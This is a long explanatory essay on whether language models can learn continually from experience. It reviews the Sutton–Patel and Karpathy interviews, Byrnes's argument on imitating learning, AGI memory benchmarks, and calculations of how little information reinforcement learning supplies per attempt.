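On 26 September 2025, Patel published an interview in which Richard Sutton argued that language models are the wrong starting point for building a machine that learns from experience. Many researchers expected to pretrain a model on human text and then let it learn from its own actions. Sutton thought the pretraining would not help with the later learning.

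Sutton began by arguing that pretraining teaches a network what a person would say in a given situation, which he distinguished from knowing what will happen. In his view, people have a model of the world, and the network only copies what they say.

To learn from experience, an agent also needs a way to tell, during ordinary use, whether it acted well or predicted correctly. Sutton calls this ground truth. For an action it is the reward, which depends on having a goal, and for a prediction it is what happens next. He said that a language model has no goal and doesn't change when something unexpected happens, so it has neither kind of ground truth.

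Defenders of pretraining usually argue that it gives a model a good prior, meaning initial beliefs that experience can then correct. Sutton answered that a prior has to be a belief about something, and that without ground truth, nothing makes that belief right or wrong.

### Prediction and surprise

Patel replied that next-token prediction already means predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. That is an accurate description of pretraining. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, training tries to reduce

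surprise = −log p

A token to which the model gave a 90% probability has a surprise of 0.11, and one to which it gave 10% has a surprise of 2.30. Sutton objected that the next token is the model's own action, or what it should say, rather than what the world does in response.

This is only partly right. The training text includes both sides of conversations, and programs followed by their output, so pretraining does teach a model to predict replies and results. But other people took the actions in those texts, and their records can mislead. For example, engineers mostly restart a server when it is already failing, so a model trained on their logs might come to expect trouble after a restart. Someone who had also restarted healthy servers would know that restarting doesn't cause the trouble.

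Sutton's case is stronger for a model in use. Patel said that a user can ask a model what reply it expects and get a prediction. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said the model would not be surprised if the answer proved wrong. By surprise he meant a lasting adjustment, so a model saying that it was surprised would not count.

If the programming assistant described earlier predicts that the programmer will accept os.path, but the programmer asks for pathlib instead, the assistant switches to pathlib for the rest of that session. Patel gave a similar example from mathematics, in which a model writes out one approach, identifies it as wrong and starts again. But the system doesn't measure how much probability the model had assigned to the programmer's request, or adjust the weights to raise that probability.

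Predicting an event and learning from it when it happens are therefore different abilities. Language models clearly have some ability to predict events, but whether they learn from them depends on whether a change in the context window counts as learning. Karpathy (2025) thought Sutton had not fully answered Patel on this point. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, his written response to the interview, he regarded in-context learning and memory files as ways of learning that use text instead of weights.

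### Do language models have a world model?

Sutton defines a world model as something that lets an agent predict what would happen. A week after the interview, Patel returned to the question in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He admitted that pretraining does not specifically teach a model how its own actions will affect the world. But he used language models to learn about biology, AI and history, and found them so flexible and coherent that he thought they must have a deep representation of the world. He said that refusing to call this a world model means defining the term by how a system came to have one instead of by what it can do.

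His evidence doesn't settle the matter, because someone can explain biology well from books and still be poor at predicting how an experiment will turn out. A better test would be to have the model predict an outcome that isn't recorded in its training data. The experiment with companies' annual reports, described earlier, was roughly this kind of test. The model's predictions of share prices were no better than chance at first, and there is limited evidence that they improved after it trained on the actual price movements.

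Share prices are unusually hard to predict, so the poor start is weak evidence about how well language models predict simpler consequences, such as what happens when a program deletes a file. The improvement is more relevant to Sutton's argument because it suggests that outcomes in the world can correct a pretrained language model's predictions, which should be possible if pretraining provides a usable prior.

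Patel also considered how a language model could learn to predict the results of its actions. The obvious method is to fine-tune it on every token it observes while working, including error messages and replies. Researchers had told him that the simplest version of this does not work very well in practice. He gave no details, but the results on forgetting and on fine-tuning with short texts suggest likely reasons.

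### Whether a language model has a goal

Sutton prefers the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton said this was not a real goal, because predicting a token does not influence which token arrives.

Patel then pointed to models that had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, and suggested that they surely had the goal of solving the problem. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he doubted that this success would extend to the physical world, where an agent can't simply compute what will happen.

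This is a large concession. Karpathy noted that the leading companies now use reinforcement learning on all their strongest models, so "no goal" describes pretraining better than it describes the finished product. Programming is also closer to the physical world than Sutton's contrast implies. Programmers usually can't predict how users will react to a change, and Cursor later trained Composer on those reactions.

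A weaker form of the objection still holds, because engineers choose the tasks, build the practice environments and decide what to reward. Patel, summarizing Sutton's position, describes these environments as playgrounds that people have furnished to teach particular skills. The kind of agent Sutton wants would also get rewards from its designers, but it would encounter its problems in the course of its own work.

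### How Sutton reads "The Bitter Lesson"

Many language model researchers believed that Sutton had provided the best argument for their approach. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective by a large margin. The cost of computation keeps falling, so methods that can use more of it keep improving. Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, explains that researchers are always tempted to build expert knowledge into their systems, but search and learning keep outperforming those systems. Language models improve reliably with more computation, so they seemed a clear example of the methods Sutton favored.

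Sutton told Patel that language models use enormous amounts of computation but are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and that they can grow only until they run out of internet text. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Grouping language models with older systems built on human knowledge is debatable, because researchers wrote the rules of those systems by hand, whereas a language model extracts its knowledge from text by a general learning method.

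Patel objected that Sutton's opponents also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, but want to begin with a language model. Sutton admitted that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because people become attached to the human-knowledge approach and then lose to those who use a method that scales. Later in the interview, he called the bitter lesson an observation about one period of history that need not hold for the next 70 years.

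Sutton is predicting from past cases, the best known of which is Go. AlphaGo started from human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing itself and became stronger. Patel replied in his October episode that AlphaGo was already better than any human. AlphaZero also used much more computation, so the comparison doesn't show that human games weakened AlphaGo. In his view, human data stops helping much at a large enough scale. The example therefore supports Sutton on which approach wins eventually, and Patel on whether human data can lead to a superhuman system first.

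Karpathy doubts that Go is much evidence either way. Go is a simple, closed environment, which he compares to a harder version of tic-tac-toe, and nobody knows how to set up the whole world as such a game. But he agrees with Sutton that people shape language models at every stage, from the pretraining text to the mix of practice environments. Nobody has a single algorithm that could learn from experience alone once released into the world.

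### Whether animals learn by imitation

Sutton also distrusts imitation because he sees so little of it in nature. Babies wave their hands and move their eyes, he said, and no one shows them which movements to make. Psychologists describe basic processes for learning to predict and for learning by trial and error, but none for imitation. Only people go to school, and they start late, while squirrels learn about their world without it. He thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, since language is only "a small veneer on the surface".

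Patel answered that children try to make the sounds their mothers make. He also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how skills pass between generations. An Arctic hunter needs to know how to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat safely. No one could work all this out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to trial and error. Patel was more interested in that addition, because humans can make semiconductors and other animals can't.

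They were partly using the word "imitation" in different senses. A child who hears a word knows what sound to aim for but has to find the muscle movements that produce it by trying. In pretraining, a language model is given the exact token it should have produced. Karpathy sides with Sutton here. Animals watch demonstrations, he writes, but nobody operates their bodies by remote control to train them. The nearest case he can think of is an adult holding a child's hand to guide a spoon. A language model would come closer to human imitation if it read someone's worked solution, attempted the problem and received a reward for a correct answer.

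Pretraining could still be useful to a machine even if Sutton is right that animals don't learn that way. The machine may have to make up for something that animals get in another way.

### Ghosts, zebras and evolution

Karpathy thinks this missing ingredient is evolution. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learning agent with random weights would. He argues that its brain starts with powerful settings encoded in its DNA, and that much of what looks like learning in animals is either the brain maturing or small adjustments to what is already there.

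AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they have a vast number of documents. Karpathy therefore describes pretraining as "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from nothing. Developers can then add reinforcement learning, which he considers closer to the right method. Amodei later made a similar comparison.

Karpathy called the resulting systems ghosts, because they are imperfect copies of humanity distilled from its documents. Further training might make them more like animals. They might also stay permanently different, as aeroplanes are from birds, and still change the world. He was unsure about these possibilities and thought there was a very good chance that researchers would find more powerful approaches. In a later interview with Patel, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes, he said that developers should try to make their ghosts more like animals over time.

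Patel objected in that interview that evolution gives an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. According to Zvi, Karpathy agreed that DNA contains learning algorithms in a remarkably compressed form, but said the goal is to build something useful rather than an animal. The zebra suggests that evolution supplies some ready-made skills too. Still, Patel's objection exposes a gap in the comparison. Pretraining clearly gives a model a great deal of knowledge, but it is much less clear that it gives the model a way of learning as good as an animal's.

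### Patel connects imitation with reinforcement learning

In his October reflection, Patel accepted much of Sutton's criticism. He agreed that most of a language model's computation goes to running it after release, when it learns nothing, and that its training takes the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. But he argued in *Thoughts on Sutton*, the written version, that imitation and learning from experience are continuous and complementary, while Sutton treats them as opposites.

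He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The model guesses the next token and earns a reward according to how good its guess was. A simple case shows how close the two are. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability p. Ordinary pretraining adjusts the weights in the direction that raises log p fastest. If the model instead picked a token at random according to its probabilities, and earned 1 for the correct one and 0 for any other, the average adjustment would be

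p × (the pretraining adjustment)

The reinforcement learning adjustment has the same direction as the pretraining one, but when p is 0.001 it is on average a thousand times smaller. The model produces the right token only once in a thousand tries, while pretraining supplies it every time. This is a good reason to begin with imitation, because a model with random weights would hardly ever earn a reward for a long proof or a working program.

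Sutton's distinction remains, however, because an agent's action affects what it encounters next, while a language model's prediction doesn't change the next token in a document.

Patel cared more about whether imitation makes the later stage possible. He noted that nobody knows how to train a model from scratch to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, but that reinforcement learning on a pretrained model had done it. He borrowed Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. Their supply is limited, but a civilization could not have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without them.

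Patel suggested that a model could learn after deployment by calling fine-tuning as a tool. Reinforcement learning would reward the model for teaching itself what it needed to solve problems too long for its context window. SEAL had already tried something similar. Patel said he was agnostic about how well such methods would work. He expected language models to reach AGI first, and their successors to follow Sutton's vision.

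### Can a model copy the ability to learn?

A model might fill the gap in Karpathy's comparison by picking up a learning algorithm from imitating people as they learn. In 2026 Steven Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that this cannot work in practice. He does not claim that language models are stupid or that they can never lead to superintelligence.

Byrnes uses "real" continual learning to mean what happens in AlphaZero or a human brain. An update rule permanently changes the system, later learning builds on earlier learning, and the system can discover things nobody has shown it. He thinks discussions of language models often reduce this to keeping track of information, but no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a leading expert.

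Byrnes asks the reader to imagine a transformer that learns to predict the moves of a deep Q-network, a game-playing program. The program starts with random weights and gets better at the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of training. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights. The transformer may play well, but Byrnes doesn't think it would keep improving over the next 10 million moves and discover strategies that the program never used. To do so, it would have to reproduce millions of weight updates in its temporary internal calculations. He says the only practical way to find out what those updates would produce is to run them, and a system that runs them is no longer learning by imitation.

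Much of the long discussion under the essay was about models taking notes. One commenter argued that a model doesn't have to do all its learning in a single calculation, because it can write down an insight and build on it later. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which a model whose training data contains no linear algebra is given a textbook on the subject in its context window. He predicted that the model could not extend the ideas in the book.

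His reason is that a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. If this takes more steps than the model has layers, the model can't complete it in one pass. The model can write a note and make another pass, but the note enters at the first layer as ordinary text, so the model has to interpret it from scratch. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so after a few weeks the same page makes sense to her.

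The commenter agreed that current models would fail this test, but said that a better model might write explanations that its own lower layers could quickly use, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to do so. The model could then look up the stored results of reading those explanations, much as it would draw on updated weights. Byrnes replied that such notes are just more textbook material, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. Neither knew how many steps the subject requires or how far a good explanation could reduce that number. Byrnes said that nobody had run the experiment.

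The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning this deep, because models already know the established theory and plenty of easier discoveries remain. The commenter questioned how much depends on Byrnes' main claim but did not dispute the claim itself.

Other readers pointed to methods that do change weights, such as Doc-to-LoRA, in which the company Sakana AI trains a second network to produce a LoRA adapter almost instantly. These methods do not contradict the essay's title, since the learning comes from the software that makes the update. For the same reason, the essay's argument does not rule out Patel's proposal of fine-tuning as a tool. Byrnes also holds a stronger view, that a closed group of language models could not invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. He offered little argument for it in the discussion and said that time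 would tell. The self-distillation experiments described earlier do not test this view, because the teacher model was always given the new information.

Some readers thought researchers had already refuted the narrower claim. One cited experiments in which a transformer trained on another agent's learning history improved faster than that agent. Byrnes answered that someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game can then win in two, because they have learned how to win that game rather than how to learn. The reader conceded that the graph of the results did not show the transformer surpassing the best play in its training data. Byrnes proposed a clearer test in which the training data would end before the original agent had finished improving, to see whether the transformer would continue to improve on its own.

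Another reader reported a small, related experiment in which a network learned to imitate a standard method for choosing among several slot machines with unknown payouts. Its training covered 50 steps, and it continued to learn successfully until step 100. The network did imitate a learner, but the method only has to track how often it has tried each machine and the average payout. A network can hold those few numbers in its temporary state far more easily than it could hold the changing weights of a deep Q-network.

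## October 2025: Karpathy puts working agents a decade away

On 17 October 2025, three weeks after the Sutton interview, Patel published a conversation with Andrej Karpathy titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. People in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents, and Karpathy had answered that this would be the decade of agents. He told Patel that an agent should be something like an employee or an intern, and that nobody would yet give an intern's job to Claude or Codex, although he used both every day. In his view, the models weren't intelligent enough, were too limited outside text, couldn't operate a computer well and lacked continual learning, so a user couldn't tell them something and expect them to remember it. He thought it would take about ten years to fix these problems.

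In June, Patel had called learning on the job the bottleneck. Karpathy treated it as one of several gaps, and one of Patel's own anecdotes supports that view. Patel said he had put good examples in the context window for his podcast tasks, but that perhaps he should have tried fine-tuning. A mutual friend, Andy Matuschak, had tried examples, fine-tuning and retrieval to get models to write good flashcards, and was never satisfied with the cards. If neither examples nor fine-tuning helps, the model has problems besides forgetting. But Patel gave no details of Matuschak's attempts, and Zvi, who thought the task sounded "super doable", suspected the setup was at fault.

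### Why ten years

Patel asked why it would take a decade instead of one year or fifty. Karpathy said he had spent about 15 years watching how people's predictions about AI turned out. The remaining problems looked solvable but difficult to him, and when he averaged it all out, he said, "it just feels like a decade to me".

He had made one of the early mistakes himself at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent meant to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which didn't exist in a useful form at the time. He also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists, whose numbers have since grown.

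These cases are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show how long the remaining work will take. Zvi agreed that the failed web agent came too early, but thought that new abilities tend to follow quickly once the groundwork exists.

Karpathy also assumed that AI would change about as much in the next ten years as it had in the last ten. He once took a network for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun had trained in 1989 and gave it 33 years' worth of better algorithms. This halved its errors, but further gains required more data and longer training. He concluded that no single advance dominates and that everything has to improve together. Zvi thought the pace of change might be his fundamental disagreement with Karpathy. He found it strange to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble the decade before, because investment in AI had grown enormously and AI was already speeding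 up AI research. Karpathy answered a similar point from Patel by saying that coding agents were poor at code nobody had written before. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Karpathy reversed his low opinion of agents two months later.

### How a date for agents became a date for AGI

The interview's title presented Karpathy's estimate for agents as a date for AGI. Fortune (2025) first reported that he thought working agents were a decade away. A day later, the magazine's *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he put AGI at least a decade away.

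Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. An agent that could replace any office worker would meet that definition except for physical work. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the interview, pointed out that he uses "agent" for a model that runs tools in a loop, and that coding agents of this kind already existed. Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, objected to the definition of AGI and, much like Lambert, wanted to judge whole AI systems instead of language models alone.

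Karpathy clarified on X the next day that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI house party, but optimistic compared with those of AI skeptics. According to Roytburg, he also wrote that ten years should count as a "very bullish timeline for AGI", so he accepted the headline's reading. Zvi inferred that people at these parties must expect AGI in one or two years, sooner than most forecasters did. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) gives median dates of 2029 for Kokotajlo and about 2032 for Eli Lifland, two forecasters behind *AI 2027*, though it isn't clear that they were predicting the same thing. Lifland's date is only about three years earlier than Karpathy's.

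### Working memory and hazy recollection

Karpathy compares the context window to a person's working memory, and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. A model can give roughly correct answers about a book from its weights alone, but it does much better with the full chapter in its context window.

Patel put numbers on the difference, using a version of Meta's open model Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Its developers pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens. If each weight takes 16 bits, the storage available for each token of training text is

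70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits

For each token in its context window, the model saves about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, roughly 35 million times as much as its weights store per token of training data. Patel wondered whether this difference explains why models seem to learn so intelligently within a session, and Karpathy more or less agreed.

But the two figures measure different things. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any token. The model computes the rest of the 2.6 million bits from the text and its weights, and it uses as much space for "the" as for the most important word on the page. These results store what the model has just read in a convenient form, and they normally disappear when the session ends.

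The figure of 0.07 bits per token is an average over all the training text, and Zvi noted that most tokens contain little new information. Karpathy said that a model can recite a random sequence after training on it once or twice, so the weights can take in far more than 0.07 bits from a particular token.

Learning can even reduce the amount that needs storing. Someone who notices that every point in a long table lies on the line y = 2x + 1 can throw the table away, keep two numbers and predict points that were never in it. Without that rule, the whole table is no help in predicting a new point. So a large working store helps explain why a model can answer detailed questions about a document, but it doesn't show how much the model will improve at its next task.

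### What sleep might add

Karpathy thinks that people build up something like a context window during the day, and that sleep transfers some of it into the brain's equivalent of weights. Language models have no such stage. He imagines one in which a model would review what had happened, think it through, write practice material about it and train on that, perhaps storing the result in a separate LoRA adapter for each person. He expects models to have very long context windows as well, using sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

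Patel asked whether continual learning might emerge by itself if developers rewarded a model for remembering things over many sessions. Karpathy doubted it, because a model with an empty context window always restarts from the same place. This only partly addresses Patel's suggestion that the model might learn to fine-tune itself or write to an external memory, because the next session would then start from a different place. Zvi agreed with Karpathy that the ability wouldn't appear automatically with current techniques but thought other techniques could provide it. He also doubted that anyone knows how sleep provides it in people.

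### Why a model can't just train on its own reflections

In the same interview, Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible" and said he wanted models to learn from books more as people do. In pretraining, a model only predicts a book's next token. Human readers, he said, use a book as a set of prompts for thinking or for discussion with friends, and they gain knowledge by working with the material.

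A possible remedy is to train the model on its own written thoughts about the book, but Karpathy said that doing this for too long makes the model worse because its outputs are "silently collapsed". Each output looks reasonable, but together they cover a tiny part of what someone could think about the subject. He said, for example, that ChatGPT tells only about three jokes. Similarly, a model asked ten times for its thoughts on a chapter gives nearly the same answer every time.

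Training could make this worse. Suppose a model mentions an objection to a book's argument in 5% of its reflections. The chance that ten reflections all omit it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If training on ten that omit it lowers the rate to 3%, the chance that the next ten all omit it rises to 74%. Someone checking the reflections one by one might never notice that the objection was disappearing.

Developers could reward a model for variety. Karpathy thought this would probably work up to a point, though he hadn't run the experiments. If developers rewarded variety too heavily, the model might drift into rare words or invent its own language. He suspected that companies hadn't tried harder because most uses of a model don't require many different answers.

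Karpathy offered no measurements of the collapse, and the experiments on self-written training data suggest it isn't inevitable. SEAL and self-distillation both improved models by training them on their own output, but documents supplied the new information and the researchers controlled the training closely. The later experiments in which continual self-distillation sometimes collapsed are closer to what he feared.

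Karpathy thinks people also collapse as they age, returning to the same thoughts, and that talking to others helps. By the same reasoning, a deployed model that learned from its users would get new material that a model training only on its own reflections would lack.

### A small "cognitive core"

Karpathy thinks pretraining fills a model with facts and also teaches it to reason and learn from its context. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core. This core might have about a billion weights, and it would be able to think, recognize when it doesn't know something and look it up. He expects that in 20 years people will be able to have very productive conversations with a model of that size. He argues that people are bad at memorizing, which forces them to look for general patterns, while models memorize so easily that their knowledge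 may distract them.

He had seen an example while writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a simple version of ChatGPT. The program trains on eight processors, which have to synchronize their weight updates. Most programmers use a standard component called DDP for this, but Karpathy had written his own. The coding models kept suggesting DDP anyway. He blamed this on their having memorized too much of how people usually do it.

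Zvi had run into similar trouble but explained it differently. He wrote that expecting the standard component is reasonable, and the problem is that telling the model about the exception doesn't overcome that expectation. If he is right, the model needs to learn better from its context, and having less knowledge might not help. This also weakens the case that a longer context window can replace continual learning, since the model already had the information it needed.

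Zvi predicted that the idea of a cognitive core would prove wrong, because knowledge is part of thinking. He wrote that a version of himself who was equally smart but knew far less would effectively be "kind of dumb". Patel wondered why the core should need even a billion weights, given how quickly small models were improving. Karpathy answered that a model needs some basic knowledge, or it would have to look things up constantly. Even a very good core would need a way to keep what it learned about its user's work.

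### GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories

The same month, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) proposed a way to measure how far current systems are from AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Yoshua Bengio and the language model critic Gary Marcus are among the paper's co-authors.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their method on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. They chose ten broad abilities from it, adapted human tests to AI, and gave each ability 10% of the total score.

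| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The storage tests measure whether an AI can keep new information and use it later. For example, a user might ask for the grocery list from an earlier conversation, or for a balance sheet in a format discussed that week. GPT-5 scored zero in all three groups, although the paper's discussion describes current models as scoring "near 0%".

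An assistant that saves notes could pass some of these tests, so the score depends partly on what counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and document search as "capability contortions", which use one strength to make up for a weakness elsewhere. They suggest that real long-term memory might be an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Lambert would probably give more credit to a system that remembers by any means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition also leaves unclear whether an AI may rely on prompting to reach the required performance.

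The equal weights are also open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions should get nine points towards general intelligence for speed alone. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-scores the same results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, so strengths can't make up for a zero. GPT-5's four working-memory scores of 100, 0, 25 and 50 have an ordinary average of 43.8. Their geometric mean is zero, or 1.9 if the zero is replaced with a tiny number.

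Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that other weights would be reasonable, and recommended reporting all ten scores along with the total. With their weights, perfect memory storage would raise GPT-5's score only from 57% to 67%. They still called memory storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck", because an AI that scored 90% overall but zero on storage would have a kind of amnesia. They thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, and named hallucinations and continual learning among the problems researchers would have to solve first.

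## Autumn 2025: how little a model learns from one rewarded attempt

Karpathy told Patel that people don't use reinforcement learning for tasks such as problem-solving, and he used a mathematics problem to show why. A model attempts the problem a hundred times, and three of the attempts reach the correct answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any mistaken steps. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work produces only one number to learn from. He said a person would never make a hundred attempts, and would review the solution to decide which parts had gone well.

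In autumn 2025, several people tried to calculate how much a model can learn from the reward for a single attempt. The answer matters for learning on the job, because employees rarely get a hundred attempts at the same task.

### How one reward reaches every token

The usual training method is the policy gradient. After each attempt, it moves the weights in the direction

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(token | context)

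π(token | context) is the probability the model gave to a token it wrote, and ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. Σ adds up these changes over all the tokens in the attempt. R is the reward, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the baseline that R must exceed. In GRPO, which many developers use, b is the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem.

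In Karpathy's example b is 0.03, so R − b is 0.97 for each of the three right attempts and −0.03 for each of the 97 wrong ones. Every token in an attempt gets the same factor, so if a right attempt contains an arithmetic slip and a later correction, training reinforces both.

The wrong attempts matter too, although Karpathy said little about them. Suppose the same wrong turn appears in 48 wrong attempts and one right one. The right attempt pushes its probability up by 0.97 and the wrong ones push it down by 48 × 0.03 = 1.44, so the model learns to avoid it. But if two right attempts happen to contain it, the upward push is 1.94 and the model learns to repeat it. Such accidents tend to cancel out over many problems, which is why the method works, but it takes many attempts.

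The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because R and b are both zero. If a model solves a problem 3% of the time and makes 16 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%.

### At most one bit per attempt

The surprise of a result, −log p, also measures how much information it carries, in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. If a model succeeds 3% of the time, a success carries about 5.06 bits and a failure only 0.04. The average over both, weighted by how often each occurs, is

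H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is the most that a right-or-wrong reward can tell the model, on average, about one attempt.

| Success rate | Most bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 3% | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 |

Karpathy's hundred attempts therefore yield at most about 19 bits, however long each attempt is. A model that succeeds 97% of the time also gets at most 0.19 bits per attempt, so turning a fairly reliable model into a very reliable one is slow.

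Pretraining gives a model a signal for every token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared pretraining with reinforcement learning in a September 2025 essay, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative later published as *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A new model has to pick each token from 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, so seeing the right one gives it up to about 16 bits of information. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits once the model predicts text reasonably well. If Karpathy's hundred attempts were each 10,000 tokens long, pretraining on those million tokens could provide about 3 million bits instead of 19.

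Ord based the 10,000-token length on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model that used about 12,000 tokens on each competition problem. Agents work for much longer. METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including input and output. Ord guessed that a million of these might be output. If so, a right-or-wrong reward provides less than a millionth of a bit per output token.

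He checked his figure for pretraining against GPT-4, assuming it had about a trillion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text. At 32 bits per weight, it could store about 3 bits per token. The result depends heavily on the model. By Patel's calculation, described earlier, Llama 3 could store only about 0.07 bits per token, so it can't have kept most of its training text. Even that is about 700 times more than reinforcement learning can provide per token when attempts are 10,000 tokens long.

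Patel returned to this limit in a later post, focusing on the success rate. He argued from scaling laws that raising a success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computation as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A model trained from scratch would therefore spend most of its training at success rates where it learns almost nothing from the reward. Developers can avoid this by pretraining the model or starting it on easier problems. Game-playing programs avoid it by playing against themselves, because an equally strong opponent keeps the success rate near 50%.

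### What a million times more computation would buy

In November 2025, Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* how much computation reinforcement learning takes in practice. He started from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. When o1 used 100 times more computation on each problem, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from roughly 20% to 80%. When OpenAI instead used 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training computation. The trend was similar in a later chart that included o3, where 10,000 times more training computation raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

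Ord then asked how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which had required about 100 times more pretraining each time. Two earlier studies suggested that thinking about 1,000 times longer could make up for 100 times less training. Reinforcement learning seemed to need twice as many factors of ten as longer thinking for the same gain, so Ord estimated that it would have to be scaled up about 1,000,000 times.

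He called the result an educated guess. The figures for reinforcement learning come mostly from one company's charts of results on one mathematics competition, and one of the two earlier studies was about board games. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

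The limit on bits per attempt doesn't fully explain Ord's trend either. A method that always got 10,000 times less information from each unit of computation would need 10,000 times as much computation for the same result, but each further tenfold increase would help as much as it does in pretraining. Returns would diminish faster than in pretraining only if the method became less efficient as training went on, which could happen because harder problems need longer attempts.

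Reinforcement learning had nevertheless required little computation for what it achieved, because developers began with so little of it. Ord supposed, for illustration, that o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to the computation used in pretraining. Ten times as much for o3 would then add only 10%. But a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company already used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A tenfold increase from there would multiply total training computation by 5.5. Ord expected another jump or two in reasoning ability before further gains required far more computation.

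Eight months later, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, still described reinforcement learning's successes as growing. This shows that a strict limit on bits is compatible with large gains, and it doesn't contradict Ord, who had allowed for some further progress.

Ord had suggested a way to reconcile the two in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He thinks reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining teaches broadly. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became far better than people at particular Atari games, but learning one game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose as targets, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 found abilities that the developers hadn't known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as training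 shifts toward reinforcement learning. If he is right, training a model to do expense reports will not make it much better at tax returns, which is close to Patel's complaint that each task needs its own training.

### Very small adapters

If reinforcement learning gives a model so little information, a very small set of added weights should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this in *LoRA Without Regret* by training a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run could supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA adapter, with a rank of 1, adds about 3 million weights to this model.

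The smallest adapter did as well as full fine-tuning, as far as the researchers could tell from the noisy results. A second model, trained on a larger and harder set of problems, made nearly identical progress with either method and learned to backtrack and check its own work with both. The researchers also calculated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, had trained on 5.3 million attempts, so they predicted that a small adapter could reproduce it.

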